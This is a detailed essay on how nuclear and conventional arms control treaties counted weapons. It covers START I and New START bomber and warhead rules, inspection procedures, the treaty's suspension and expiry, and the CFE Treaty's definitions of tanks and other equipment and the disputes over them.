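Nazarkin attributes the difference between ten and eight to geography. American bombers could land and refuel at bases close to Soviet territory, whereas Soviet bombers had to fly to their targets and all the way back. Each additional ALCM cut a bomber's range by about 700 km, so Soviet bombers could not carry as many. The two thresholds made the discounted groups nearly equal in size, at 150 × 10 = 1,500 warheads for the United States and 180 × 8 = 1,440 for the Soviet Union.

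START I also applied a type rule to bombers. If one bomber was equipped for long-range nuclear ALCMs, every bomber of its type counted as equipped for them, except those that were not equipped for them and were visibly different. A B-52 that carried only bombs would therefore have counted as ten warheads if Soviet observers could not tell it from one with cruise missiles. The United States made the difference visible, so each of these aircraft counted as one warhead instead.

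Because the count depended on the type of weapon, the two sides argued over how much range made an ALCM long-range. The Soviet Union wanted to keep the 600 km threshold from SALT II, which Nazarkin says was the maximum reach of Soviet air defences using interceptor aircraft. A bomber with shorter-range missiles would have to fly within reach of the interceptors to launch its missiles, so the threshold matched the reason for the discount. The United States asked for 1,500 km, then 1,000, and finally 800, the range of Tacit Rainbow, a missile it was then flight-testing. In May 1990, a few hours before he was due to leave Moscow, Secretary of State James Baker accepted 600 km and promised that Tacit Rainbow would never carry a nuclear warhead. The United States later cancelled the missile.

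The bomber rules also gave the treaty's opponents in Moscow a chance to argue against it. In March 1990 the Politburo's arms control commission met mainly to discuss the rules, and the meeting turned into an argument over whether the Soviet Union needed START at all. Oleg Baklanov, the Central Committee secretary for defence, told Gorbachev that the treaty would damage Soviet security. According to Nazarkin, Gorbachev overruled him.

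### The accounts for 1990

The Federation of American Scientists' compilation for September 1990 lists 189 American B-52s with cruise missiles, counted as 1,968 warheads. The first 150 count as 10 warheads each, or 1,500, which leaves 468 for the other 39 aircraft, or 12 each. Another 290 B-52s and 95 B-1s count as one warhead each, bringing the total to 2,353 warheads for 574 bombers.

START I let the United States choose which bombers it placed above the threshold of 150, and the choice affected the total. If it had named 39 aircraft equipped for 20 ALCMs each, they would have counted as 780 warheads instead of 468. A country with a mixed fleet could lower its warhead count by putting the bombers with the largest capacity in the flat-rate group and declaring those with less capacity as the excess.

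Maximum loads for the whole 1990 fleet can only be estimated. Ford (2010), in *The “New START” Agreement*, gives 20 weapons for a B-52. Hans Kristensen, who tracks nuclear forces at the Federation of American Scientists, gives up to 16 for Russian bombers and a middle figure of 12 for American and Russian bombers together. Both were writing about the fleets of 2010. With their figures applied to the aircraft of 1990, and 12 used wherever nothing better is available, the comparison looks like this:

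| Bombers in September 1990 | Number | Counted number | Rough maximum load |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, with ALCMs, first 150 | 150 | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| US, with ALCMs, the rest | 39 | 468 | 468 |
| US, all others | 385 | 385 | 4,620 |
| **US total** | **574** | **2,353** | **8,088** |
| Soviet, with ALCMs | 99 | 792 | 1,584 |
| Soviet, all others | 63 | 63 | 756 |
| **Soviet total** | **162** | **855** | **2,340** |

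On these assumptions, the treaty counted a little under 30 percent of American bomber capacity and about 37 percent of Soviet capacity. Most of the American discount comes from the one-warhead rule that Akhromeyev offered at Reykjavik, which supports Nazarkin's complaint about that rule. The discount on cruise missiles is smaller and more even between the two sides.

Although START I counted bombers at less than their capacity, its number for cruise missiles was still higher than the US stock in 1990. The Washington Post reported that year that the US Strategic Air Command had 1,584 ALCMs, while the treaty attributed 1,968 warheads to the bombers carrying them. According to the same article, the "deliberate undercounting of bomber weapons" left room for much larger stocks. The United States was planning to build 1,200 to 1,460 advanced cruise missiles, 1,633 new SRAMs and thousands of bombs,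 all of which the treaty would allow.

### One warhead for every bomber

New START dropped the distinction between cruise missiles and bombs and counted each deployed nuclear bomber as one warhead. For missiles, by contrast, the treaty replaced attributed warhead numbers with the number each missile actually carried. Kristensen reports that American officials wanted actual numbers for bombers too, but Russia refused to allow inspections of the storage bunkers at its bomber bases.

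Inspectors would have needed to enter those bunkers because the aircraft are normally empty. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Some Thoughts on the Bomber Counting Rule* (2010) suggests that Russia may have wanted to keep inspectors off its bomber bases, or that Russia, unlike the United States, may not have regarded weapons stored there as deployed. The Center quotes the arms control analyst Tom Collina as saying that the negotiators had to pick an arbitrary number of warheads to count per bomber, and "they chose one."

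Under the 2002 Moscow Treaty, the United States had counted bomber weapons as deployed if they were on the aircraft or in storage at a bomber base. According to Kristensen, it then moved large numbers of bombs and cruise missiles from those bases to central depots over about five years, leaving only the weapons it meant to count. Under New START, moving weapons off a base no longer changed the count. A base with 22 nuclear-armed B-52s counted as 22 warheads whether its bunkers were empty or held hundreds of weapons.

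Ford worked out what the rule meant for the American fleet of 2010:

- 44 B-52s × 20 weapons = 880
- 16 B-2s × 16 weapons = 256
- total capacity = 1,136, counted as 60

Under START I, the same fleet would have counted as 44 × 10 + 16 × 1 = 456 warheads, assuming that all the B-52s were equipped for cruise missiles. START I already counted bombers at well below what they could carry, and the new rule widened the gap.

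### The dispute over the "fake" count

Kristensen called the new rule "fake" within days of the treaty's announcement. He estimated that the United States had about 2,100 deployed strategic warheads, which would count as 1,650 under New START, and that Russia had 2,600, which would count as 1,740. By his estimates, the rules would leave 1,310 warheads uncounted across the two countries. He counted the weapons he believed were assigned to the bombers, so his figures are a better guide to the real undercount than Ford's maximum loads. They are still an outsider's estimates, because both governments kept the actual numbers secret.

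His main concern was how the two countries could use the room that undercounting bombers left under the warhead limit. START I had a separate limit of 4,900 missile warheads, so a country could not use all of that room for missiles. New START had no such sublimit. With 60 bombers counted as 60 warheads, the United States could put the other 1,490 of its permitted 1,550 warheads on missiles.

Defenders of the rule had a precedent. The Center quotes Steven Pifer, a former American diplomat, who pointed out that START I had also counted bombers below their capacity and that the United States had sought such treatment for some 40 years. Bombers are poor weapons for a surprise attack because they take hours to reach their targets and their commanders can call them back. Missiles arrive much faster and cannot be recalled after launch.

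Pifer was right about the history, and the argument about speed is a good reason to count a bomb as less than a missile warhead. But Kristensen's point about missiles still holds. If slow weapons count for less because they are less dangerous, it makes little sense to let a country use the room this frees under the limit to deploy more fast ones. Kristensen thought Russia probably would not do so, because it was retiring old missiles faster than it could use the extra room. He also expected the United States to reduce the number of warheads on each of its submarine missiles. He objected more to what the treaty permitted than to what he thought would happen.

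The Center also defended the rule by arguing that an empty bomber carries no warheads, so counting even one is too many. This is consistent with New START's treatment of missiles, which did not count warheads stored in depots. But weapons in a bunker on a bomber's own base are closer to use than most stored weapons, and the United States had counted them as deployed until then.

Russia's refusal of inspections explains why the treaty did not count real loads, but not why it counted each bomber as one weapon. Kristensen asked why the negotiators had not chosen ten, as in START I, or twelve, his middle figure for capacity. Like a count of one, either number could have been used without access to Russian bunkers. Ten would also have been far more accurate than one. It would have counted the 60 American bombers as 600 weapons, and Kristensen's estimates imply that about 510 were actually assigned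 to them.

The defenders quoted by the Center do not really answer this. A likely explanation is that a higher number would have caused problems for both governments. At ten per bomber, the United States would have had 950 warheads left for missiles instead of 1,490. It could have met the lower figure by taking warheads off its submarine missiles, but Russia had reason to dislike that too. The United States could have put the warheads back later, while Russian missiles were already loaded close to capacity. Kristensen thinks both sides resisted significant changes to their forces, and a count of one made such changes easier to avoid.

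Ford criticised the publicity, which described the 30 percent cut from the Moscow Treaty's limit as a cut of a third. He noted that the Moscow Treaty had set a range of 1,700 to 2,200 warheads, and that the new limit of 1,550 is only 8.8 percent below the bottom of that range. He then added up the American force with one warhead on each of its 450 ICBMs and 336 submarine missiles and a full load on every bomber. The total was 1,922 warheads, above the bottom of the Moscow Treaty's range.

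That example uses all 846 missiles and bombers that the United States had in 2010, but New START allowed only 700 to be deployed. Correcting this makes Ford's case stronger. With 60 fully loaded bombers and 1,490 warheads on the 640 missiles still permitted, the United States could have deployed 1,136 + 1,490 = 2,626 weapons while complying with a limit of 1,550. It would have needed to keep its bombers loaded, which the rules allowed but it had no plans to do.

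Ford said he was not complaining about the treaty itself. He cared more about transparency than about numbers and thought "the sky wouldn't fall" if both sides loaded up their bombers. The Center agreed that the risk was small. It recalled that the Bush administration had told the Senate in 2002 that Russia could arrange its forces however it liked under the Moscow Treaty. Each side could still count the other's bombers by satellite, and both had learned from fifteen years of START I what those aircraft could carry. Russian planners could therefore make the same calculation Ford had. The count was most likely to mislead newspaper readers who took 1,550 for the number of weapons.

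## New START: counting the warheads actually on missiles

New START counted the warheads on missiles much more precisely than START I had, though it counted bombers more crudely. The United States and Russia signed the treaty in April 2010, and it took effect in February 2011. Article III of the *New START Treaty* counts missile warheads as "the number of reentry vehicles emplaced" on each side's deployed missiles. A submarine missile that could carry eight warheads but held four counted as four, and another missile on the same submarine might count as three. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* calls it the first treaty to provide for verifying actual warhead numbers.

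The change suited the United States, which had taken many warheads off its missiles under START I without getting credit for removing them. Either country could now remove warheads from any missile, lower its count by the same number and report the new total at the next data exchange, held every six months. It could also put them back later, because warheads in storage still did not count.

The treaty set three limits, with a counting rule for each:

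| Limit | Items counted | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 700 | Deployed ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers | Each counts as one |
| 1,550 | Warheads on deployed missiles and bombers | Each reentry vehicle on a missile counts as one; each bomber counts as one |
| 800 | Missile launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not | Each counts as one |

A reentry vehicle counted as one warhead, whatever was inside it. The United States could put conventional warheads on its missiles, but according to the Congressional Research Service, they would have counted toward the limit of 1,550.

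The new rule also changed what each side needed to monitor. Flight tests no longer affected the count, so each side shared telemetry from at most five launches a year, instead of nearly all of them as under START I. The two sides also gave up their permanent monitoring posts at missile factories. In return, each had to let the other's officers check the number of warheads on a particular missile against a number declared in advance.

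### One missile at a time

The treaty called these visits Type One inspections. The treaty, its *Annex on Inspection Activities* and the Congressional Research Service's account give the following sequence for a base with missile silos:

1. The owner marks every missile with a *unique identifier*, usually its factory serial number, which it may never change. It repeats the mark on or near the launcher, enters it in a shared database and notifies the other side when the missile moves.
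2. The inspectors fly to an agreed point of entry. Within four hours of landing, they name the type of inspection and the base they want to see.
3. At the base, the host hands over a list showing how many warheads are on each missile there.
4. The inspectors choose one missile from the list.
5. The host takes them to the silo, and they confirm its position with a satellite receiver.
6. They read the missile's identifier and look at its front end. The host may cover the reentry vehicles to hide their design, but the inspectors must be able to see how many there are.
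7. They compare that number with the one on the list and record any discrepancy or unanswered question in a report.

The order of steps 3 and 4 is the main deterrent to false declarations. The owner must declare a number for every missile at the base before it knows which one the inspectors will pick, so any false entry on the list could be discovered.

The host kept a good deal of control over the rest. It took all the photographs and supplied the satellite receivers, so the inspectors tested the receivers at two reference points, one chosen by each side, and then sealed them in a container until they reached the silo. The reading there had to match the declared position to within 12 seconds of latitude and longitude, or about 370 metres from north to south.

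If the host said that an object on the front of a missile was not nuclear, the host had the right to prove it with a neutron detector. The inspectors had no right to scan objects of their own choosing. They could count reentry vehicles but did not learn what was inside them.

Each year, each side could carry out ten Type One inspections and eight Type Two inspections, which covered places that held only non-deployed weapons, such as storage sites and test ranges. According to State Department figures, the two sides carried out 328 inspections before visits stopped in March 2020. Nine full years at the maximum rate come to 2 × 18 × 9 = 324, so both governments used practically all the inspections the treaty allowed.

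Ten missiles a year is still a small sample. Suppose a country has 600 deployed missiles and secretly puts two extra warheads on 30 of them, adding 60 warheads. If all ten inspections go to missile bases and the inspectors choose missiles at random, the chance that they miss every overloaded missile is about 0.95^10, or 60 percent. Over nine years and 90 inspections, it falls to 0.95^90, or about 1 percent. These figures somewhat overstate the chance of detection, because some Type One inspections went to bomber bases and inspectors could not reach submarines on patrol.

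### Empty silos and test launchers

The Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation's *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers* (2010), a State Department fact sheet, lists some odd results of START I's rule that empty silos and submarine tubes counted as full. Four American submarines converted to carry conventional cruise missiles still counted together as having 96 ballistic missile launchers. START I attributed eight warheads to each missile, so the submarines counted as carrying 768 warheads, although they could not launch any.

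New START counted a launcher as deployed only if it held a missile. When a country removed a missile with three warheads from its silo for maintenance, its total under the limit of 700 fell by one and its warhead total fell by three. The silo still counted under the limit of 800. The same applied to a submarine's launch tubes during a long overhaul, and the United States expected to have up to two submarines in overhaul at any time. Each country had to notify the other whenever it removed or installed a missile.

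The limit of 800 existed largely because of this rule. New START did not limit the number of missiles in storage, so a country with hundreds of uncounted empty silos could have filled them quickly and broken out of the treaty.

New START kept some of START I's deeming clauses, including the one for launch canisters. Training silos and launchers at test ranges or space-launch sites counted as non-deployed even when they had missiles in them. A new silo began to count when builders first installed and closed its door, rather than when they poured the concrete, as under START I.

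New START also kept the requirement of distinguishability. A country could stop counting a bomber by altering it so that it could no longer carry nuclear weapons, but the altered bomber had to look different from nuclear bombers of the same type. The two kinds could not share an air base unless both governments agreed.

### The converted tubes and bombers

START had made it expensive to take a launcher out of the count. A country had to blow up a silo or dig it out to a depth of eight metres, and on a submarine it had to remove the whole missile section or cut out the tubes. Under New START, it could disable a single submarine tube by removing the hatch and the gas generator that ejects the missile. For silos and bombers, it could also devise its own method. According to the Congressional Research Service, it might have to demonstrate that method to the other side, which had no right to reject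 it.

The United States disabled 56 launch tubes, four of the 24 on each of its 14 missile submarines, and converted 41 B-52H bombers to conventional weapons. When the limits took effect in February 2018, it declared exactly 800 launchers and bombers. Russia's foreign ministry replied that it could not confirm that the 56 tubes and 41 bombers were unable to launch or carry nuclear weapons. If these had still counted, the American total would have been 897. The United States responded that it had followed the procedures in the treaty.

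The treaty text favours the American side. An agreed statement in the Protocol expressly allows converted and working tubes on the same submarine, and the United States only had to exhibit one of each to show the difference. But the Russian worry had some basis, because the converted tubes remained on submarines that still carried nuclear missiles in their other 20 tubes.

Such disputes went to the *Bilateral Consultative Commission* (BCC), which replaced START I's joint commission. The BCC also handled routine matters such as inspection equipment and the boundaries of inspection sites, and it could change the Protocol if the changes did not affect either side's substantive rights. It could not overrule a party, and New START gave the owner the final decision on conversions, with no veto like the one START I had allowed over mobile launchers. The United States could therefore meet its deadline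 even though the BCC never settled Russia's complaint.

### What happened when inspections stopped

The two governments suspended inspections in March 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic. They extended the treaty for five years in February 2021, but inspections did not resume. In August 2022 Russia withdrew its sites from inspection, arguing that Western travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from working in the United States. It then called off a BCC meeting planned for that November. On 21 February 2023 Russia announced it was suspending the treaty. It promised to keep to the limits but stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States later withheld its own.

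Shortly before the suspension, the State Department told Congress it could not certify Russia's compliance. The department thought Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of 2022 and might have exceeded it by a small number for part of the year. It did not believe Russia had gone far above the limits.

The doubt was about warheads, the only part of the count that satellites could not check. Until 2020, the United States received a declared warhead number for each missile at the bases it inspected, and could check the number for one of them. After the suspension, it could no longer get these numbers or check them.

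START I's attributed numbers would have been more reliable in one respect, because they didn't depend on inspections. Suppose a country has 300 missiles that can each carry six warheads, and puts four on each. If the treaty attributes six to the type, the missiles count as 1,800 with or without inspectors, and both sides can work this out from the number of launchers. Under New START they count as 1,200 while inspections continue. Once inspections stop, the rival knows only that the total was about 1,200 when its inspectors last looked and could now be anything up to 1,800.

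That advantage has limits. START I counted several types of missile as carrying fewer warheads than they could, and downloaded missiles needed inspections anyway. Mobile missiles are also hard to count from space, so the treaty tracked them with serial numbers, notifications and factory monitoring. A government that suspends a treaty can stop all of these.

Attribution would also have been hard to reconcile with a limit of 1,550 warheads. The United States planned to have 240 operational launchers on its submarines by 2018. At START I's eight warheads for each Trident II missile, those launchers alone would have counted as 1,920 warheads. The negotiators would have needed a much higher limit, or the United States would have had to scrap launchers that it wanted to keep lightly loaded.

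An attributed count would probably have left both sides with a usable number after 2020, though one that was much larger and less informative about the real forces. It would not have kept Russia in the treaty, because President Putin justified the suspension by Western support for Ukraine, which no counting rule could have done much to change.

### After the treaty expired

New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Putin had offered to keep observing its main limits for a year. The Arms Control Association records that the United States did not respond, but its director, Kimball (2026), writes in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* that President Trump turned the offer down and that Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a new kind of arms control that included China. Lewis and Stein (2026) mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic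 for six months in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast recorded the week the treaty expired.

No negotiations followed. Putin repeated on 1 October that Russia was ready to return to talks, but Moscow had received no answer to its proposals, according to Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their joint statement set out no steps towards limits. Trump said that morning that China had offered to stop its build-up if the United States cut 2,000 weapons, but he did not explain which weapons would count. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said afterwards that there were no grounds to speak of renewed arms control talks, according to Lenta.ru's *Рябков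 оценил возможность продолжения переговоров по ядерному разоружению* (2026).

In Trump's first term, his administration wanted to count all warheads, including those in storage, under a treaty covering every American, Russian and Chinese nuclear weapon. In October 2020 Russia offered to freeze all warheads for a year in exchange for an extension of New START, but the two governments had not agreed on what counted as a warhead or how to verify the freeze, and the talks failed. Inspectors would have had to count warheads in storage depots, which neither START I nor New START had let them do.

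The proposals that followed the Shenzhen meeting would require less. Kimball wants the three countries, along with Britain and France, to freeze their forces of long-range missiles and bombers and to promise not to add warheads to them. Countries could verify the freeze mainly by satellite, but they could not check the promise about warheads without inspections. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that the United States, Russia and China might voluntarily keep to New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, without limiting warheads. It warns that such an agreement could become unstable without formal verification.

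New START did not count empty silos toward the 700. That rule would be one weakness, because satellites cannot reliably show whether a closed silo is empty, and China has not loaded all of its launchers. The three countries could avoid the problem by counting every silo as full, as START I generally did. The European Council on Foreign Relations cites an estimate by Jeffrey Lewis that China would be unlikely to exceed 700 even with a missile in every launcher.

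## The CFE Treaty: deciding what is a tank

Negotiators on strategic missiles could recognise a silo and argued mostly about what was inside it. Tanks are much easier to see than warheads, but armies own thousands of armoured vehicles that fall between a tank and a troop carrier, and two honest observers can classify them differently. This helps explain why NATO and the Warsaw Pact published such different totals in the late 1980s.

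Twenty-two states signed the *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, or CFE Treaty, in Paris on 19 November 1990. It sorts them into two groups, the 16 members of NATO and the six remaining members of the Warsaw Pact, and limits five categories of equipment between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. The ceilings were the same for both groups. The holdings below are those that the Federation of American Scientists lists for the time of signature:

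| Category | Ceiling for each group | Warsaw Pact group, declared | NATO group, declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 33,191 | 25,091 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 42,949 | 34,453 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 26,953 | 20,620 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 8,372 | 5,939 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,701 | 1,736 |

No more than 16,500 of a group's 20,000 tanks could be in active units, and the rest had to stay in designated storage sites. Further limits for nested zones kept either group from massing ground equipment in the middle of Europe. Aircraft and helicopters had no zone limits because they move too easily for anyone to check such limits.

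Each group divided its ceilings among its members, and each state was responsible only for its own share. The negotiators had considered a binding total for all of Europe but saw that one extra tank could then put all 22 states in violation. They also barred any single state from holding more than 13,300 tanks, about a third of the two groups' combined total. The State Department's report in the White House's *Letter of Transmittal* (1991) acknowledged that in practice this rule would affect only the Soviet Union.

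### What the definitions required

The treaty defines a battle tank in two steps. A general description comes first: a self-propelled armoured fighting vehicle with heavy firepower, high cross-country mobility and a high level of protection, which is not designed mainly to carry troops. Its firepower must come primarily from a high-velocity gun that fires directly at armoured and other targets. The numerical tests follow. A battle tank

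- runs on tracks,
- weighs at least 16.5 tonnes unladen, and
- has a gun of at least 75 mm calibre that can turn through 360 degrees.

Unladen weight leaves out ammunition, fuel, removable armour, tools and crew, so a vehicle's class does not depend on what it is carrying. The treaty also treats new wheeled vehicles as tanks if they meet all the other criteria. The negotiators added this rule because of one vehicle, the Centauro, which Italy was then developing.

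The other categories have their own tests. *Direct fire* means shooting at a target in the gunner's line of sight, and *indirect fire* means lobbing shells at a target that may be out of view.

| Item | What it must be |
|---|---|
| Armoured personnel carrier | Designed and equipped to carry a combat infantry squad, as a rule with a weapon under 20 mm |
| Armoured infantry fighting vehicle | Designed mainly to carry a squad, which can normally fire from inside, with a cannon of at least 20 mm |
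| Heavy armament combat vehicle | Armed with a direct-fire gun of at least 75 mm, at least 6 tonnes unladen, and neither a tank nor one of the two troop-carrying classes |
| Artillery | A gun, howitzer, mortar or multiple rocket launcher of at least 100 mm, mainly for indirect fire |
| Combat aircraft | A fixed-wing or swing-wing aircraft armed and equipped to attack targets, or a reconnaissance or electronic-warfare version of one |
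| Attack helicopter | Equipped to fire guided weapons, with an integrated system for aiming them |

The first three rows make up the category of armoured combat vehicles. Each group could have up to 30,000 of these. No more than 18,000 could be fighting vehicles or heavy armament vehicles, and no more than 1,500 of those could be heavy armament vehicles. A group that wanted its full allowance therefore had to include at least 12,000 personnel carriers, which are less useful in an attack.

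The parties settled some of the boundaries by bargaining. A Soviet 100 mm anti-tank gun could also deliver indirect fire, though not accurately, and they agreed to leave it out of the artillery count.

According to the commentary the White House sent to the Senate, the general description of a tank takes precedence over the numbers. The drafters were thinking of a future vehicle with a gun smaller than 75 mm that did a tank's job just as well. If a state built one, the parties could change the numerical tests through the *Joint Consultative Group*, a body in Vienna where every party had a seat. But the group decided by consensus, so the state that had built the vehicle could block the change.

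### From definitions to lists

An inspector in a tank park could not easily weigh a vehicle or judge what its designers mainly intended. The treaty's Protocol on Existing Types therefore named every type in service when the treaty was signed and put each one in a category, so that for listed equipment the inspector only had to recognise the type. The list of battle tanks in the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Existing Types of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* (1990) includes the American M-1, the German Leopard 2, the Soviet T-80 and the T-34 of the Second World War.

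A type rule extends each entry on the list to "all models and versions" of the vehicle, so the M-60 entry also covers the M-60A1 and the M-60A3. The parties also exchanged photographs of each type from the side, the front and above. The protocol specifies black-and-white prints of 13 by 18 centimetres, with a striped gauge beside the vehicle to show its size.

The parties also supplied technical data for each type, but accepting the lists did not mean accepting another state's data. They could agree on how to count a vehicle without agreeing on its specifications, as with the throw-weight of the SS-N-23 in START I.

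Lists work for any equipment that comes in a known set of models, AI chips included, but they go out of date. A CFE party had to notify the others when a new type or version entered service in the treaty area, and the parties then had 60 days to begin updating the lists. These updates counted as technical matters under the treaty, so no parliament had to ratify them.

Many armoured vehicles share a chassis with a troop carrier but do something else, such as carrying radios or repair equipment. The treaty calls such a vehicle a *look-alike* if it resembles a limited vehicle from outside, has no gun of 20 mm or more, and cannot carry an infantry squad because of how it was built or altered. Look-alikes did not count toward the ceilings, but their owners had to report them. Unlike New START, which required a converted bomber to look different from a nuclear one, the CFE Treaty accepted the resemblance,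 but the photographs of each look-alike had to show the inside.

To be exempt, a vehicle also had to be named on the look-alike list. The US commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article XXII* gives the example of the BTR-40, a Soviet personnel carrier. Its command version, the BTR-40 CP, was on the list and did not count. Any other version counted, even one that could not carry troops. This rule kept owners from claiming exemptions for individual vehicles.

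Many vehicles could fall outside the treaty's limit. The UK Ministry of Defence (2016) declared 1,244 armoured combat vehicles under the limit that year and 508 look-alikes outside it.

### Three Soviet vehicles

The PT-76 is an amphibious light tank. It has tracks and a 76 mm gun in a rotating turret, and it meets every numerical threshold for a battle tank except weight. Because it weighs more than 6 tonnes and is not designed to carry infantry, the protocol lists it as a heavy armament combat vehicle. Each PT-76 therefore counted toward the limit of 1,500 such vehicles rather than the limit of 20,000 tanks.

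The *BMP-1* counts as an armoured infantry fighting vehicle because its main purpose is to carry an infantry squad, which can fire from inside, and its 73 mm gun is well over the 20 mm minimum. The BMP-1 KSh has the same chassis but houses a command post. The protocol lists it as a look-alike, so an army could own any number of them.

The MT-LB was the hardest of the three to classify. It is a lightly armoured tracked vehicle that the East European armies used to carry troops. The Soviet army used most of its own to tow anti-tank guns, which the treaty did not limit, and Soviet negotiators insisted on leaving the MT-LB out. NATO eventually accepted a compromise in which the MT-LB counted as a personnel carrier unless its owner removed the seats on the left side and welded ammunition racks to the wall and floor at six points or more. The altered vehicle, called the MT-LB-AT, was classed as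 a "look-alike".

By the time the treaty was signed, the Soviet Union reported that it had altered all but 1,300 of its 10,200 MT-LBs. If the other 8,900 had counted, its total of armoured combat vehicles would have been 38,248 instead of 29,348. According to the US commentary, the alteration was as effective as those on many of NATO's look-alikes. But an army with a workshop could presumably cut out the racks and put the seats back, so the uncounted vehicles were a reserve of sorts.

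### How an item left the count

Both groups had to destroy or convert thousands of items within 40 months of the treaty's entry into force. Inspectors could watch this work at any time, and the host had no right to refuse them.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* (1990) describes four ways to destroy a tank: cutting, explosives, crushing and a wrecking ball. A crew that chose cutting had to

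1. strip out the equipment that works the weapons, and take off the turret;
2. weld the breech shut in at least two places, or cut through the ring around it;
3. cut the gun barrel within 100 mm of that ring;
4. cut through one of the pivots that hold the gun, together with its mount;
5. cut two large pieces out of the rim of the hole where the turret sat;
6. cut away the parts of the hull that hold the final drives, which turn the tracks.

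These cuts ruin the parts hardest to replace and leave damage an inspector can see. A crew using the wrecking ball had to crack the hull in at least three places and the turret in at least one.

A state could also convert some vehicles into bulldozers, cranes, fire engines and other civilian machines. The limit was 5.7 percent of its tank allowance, with a maximum of 750 tanks, and 15 percent of its allowance of armoured combat vehicles, with a maximum of 3,000. States with small allowances could convert 150 of each. The Soviet Union was allowed 13,150 tanks and 20,000 armoured combat vehicles. Applied to those allowances, the percentages come to almost exactly 750 and 3,000, so the negotiators probably chose them with the Soviet Union in mind.

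A state could remove combat aircraft from its count by converting them into unarmed trainers. Each state could reclassify up to 550 two-seat aircraft of seven older Soviet types, after technicians had removed the weapon mounts, aiming equipment and wiring. If another party reported an ambiguity within 30 days, the aircraft still counted until the parties had resolved it, so an objector could in theory delay a reclassification for ever. NATO countries did not use this option, because their own two-seaters, such as the two-seat F-16, were too useful as combat aircraft.

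A multi-purpose attack helicopter was no longer counted once its owner had removed its ability to fire guided weapons. Some types, such as the Soviet Mi-8, are on both the list of attack helicopters and the list of uncounted support helicopters. Owners classified each of these helicopters by the equipment on board, and inspectors could look inside to check.

### What did not count

Article III, which opens by telling the parties to apply "the following counting rules", subjects every item of the five categories in the treaty area to the ceilings and then makes seven exceptions. It exempts equipment that is

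- still in manufacture,
- used only for research and development,
- in a historical collection,
- decommissioned and awaiting disposal,
- awaiting export,
- in transit through the area for no more than seven days, or
- in the hands of internal security forces, if it is an armoured combat vehicle or a multi-purpose attack helicopter.

The last of these exemptions covered no more than 1,000 infantry fighting vehicles per state. The US and Soviet negotiators had also agreed not to count up to 100 Soviet Mi-24 helicopters fitted for reconnaissance and similar work. A separate declaration, which was not legally binding, left land-based naval aircraft out of the count and capped them at 400 per state.

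All seven exceptions had to match the state's normal practices. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article III* gives the example of a country that has kept about 50 tanks for research for years and suddenly declares 500. Other states could object that this was not its normal practice. If unusually high numbers persisted in more than two annual reports, the country had to explain them to the Joint Consultative Group on request.

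### Equipment moved east of the Urals

On 18 November 1990, the day before the signing, officials put their countries' data books on long tables in the Hofburg Palace in Vienna and collected one another's. The Soviet figures were far below what the Americans expected. US officials told President Bush that between 20,000 and 40,000 items were missing.

The number of Soviet tanks in the treaty area fell from 41,580 in July 1988 to 20,694 when the treaty was signed. The Soviet Union had scrapped, exported or converted a few thousand of the tanks removed, but most of them were in Asia. During the talks, the Soviet army had moved more than 57,000 pieces of equipment out of the treaty area, much of it beyond the Urals, where the treaty set no limits and did not require anything to be destroyed.

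The transfers also reduced the number of inspections. Each state had to accept inspections in proportion to its "objects of verification", mainly the units and storage sites that held equipment limited by the treaty. The Soviet total of these objects fell from about 1,500 to fewer than 1,000.

None of this broke the treaty, since no one had signed it yet. Foreign Minister Shevardnadze had set out the transfers in a letter to Secretary of State Baker in October. By January 1991, US intelligence had cut its estimate of the unexplained gap to 2,000 or 3,000 items, and the accusation of false data had become much weaker. The complaint remained that tens of thousands of weapons had escaped destruction.

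In June 1991 the Soviet Union promised to destroy or convert at least 6,000 tanks, 7,000 artillery pieces and 1,500 armoured combat vehicles east of the Urals by the end of 1995. The total of 14,500 was about a quarter of the equipment it had moved there. The promise was political rather than legal. Satellites were to check it, so the work had to leave "sufficient visible evidence", according to the Federation of American Scientists. Russia inherited the promise and missed the deadline. In May 1996 it promised to finish by 2000.

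### Army vehicles in the navy

The other dispute was over equipment that had stayed in Europe. The Soviet command had transferred three motor rifle divisions to the naval infantry and created a new force for coastal defence. It did not count their equipment, or the personnel carriers of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated the land-based missiles:

| Force | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery |
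|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal defence | 813 | 972 | 846 |
| Naval infantry | 120 | 753 | 234 |
| Strategic Rocket Forces | 0 | 1,701 | 0 |

Everyone agreed that these were tanks, guns and armoured vehicles. The Soviet Union argued that naval forces lay outside the treaty and that the Rocket Forces' vehicles were internal security equipment. The other 21 signatories replied that Article III covers all such equipment in the area unless an exception applies, and that it has none for navies. Their reading fits the text better. If a state could exempt a division by moving it to another branch of its forces, the ceilings would limit very little.

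When the Soviet defence minister, Dmitriy Yazov, refused to reconsider, the American negotiator James Woolsey told him that the United States would accept his position "over my dead body!" Baker announced in February 1991 that the treaty would not go to the Senate. The Joint Consultative Group met almost continuously that winter, but the United States and the Soviet Union settled the matter between themselves, which annoyed several allies on both sides.

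The terms are in a Soviet government statement of 14 June 1991, which the other signatories accepted as legally binding. The Soviet Union could keep the equipment in its naval units, but that equipment counted towards its ceilings. If the navy kept all 933 of its tanks, the rest of the Soviet forces could have no more than 13,150 − 933 = 12,217. The Soviet Union also had to eliminate an equal number of items elsewhere: 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured combat vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces.

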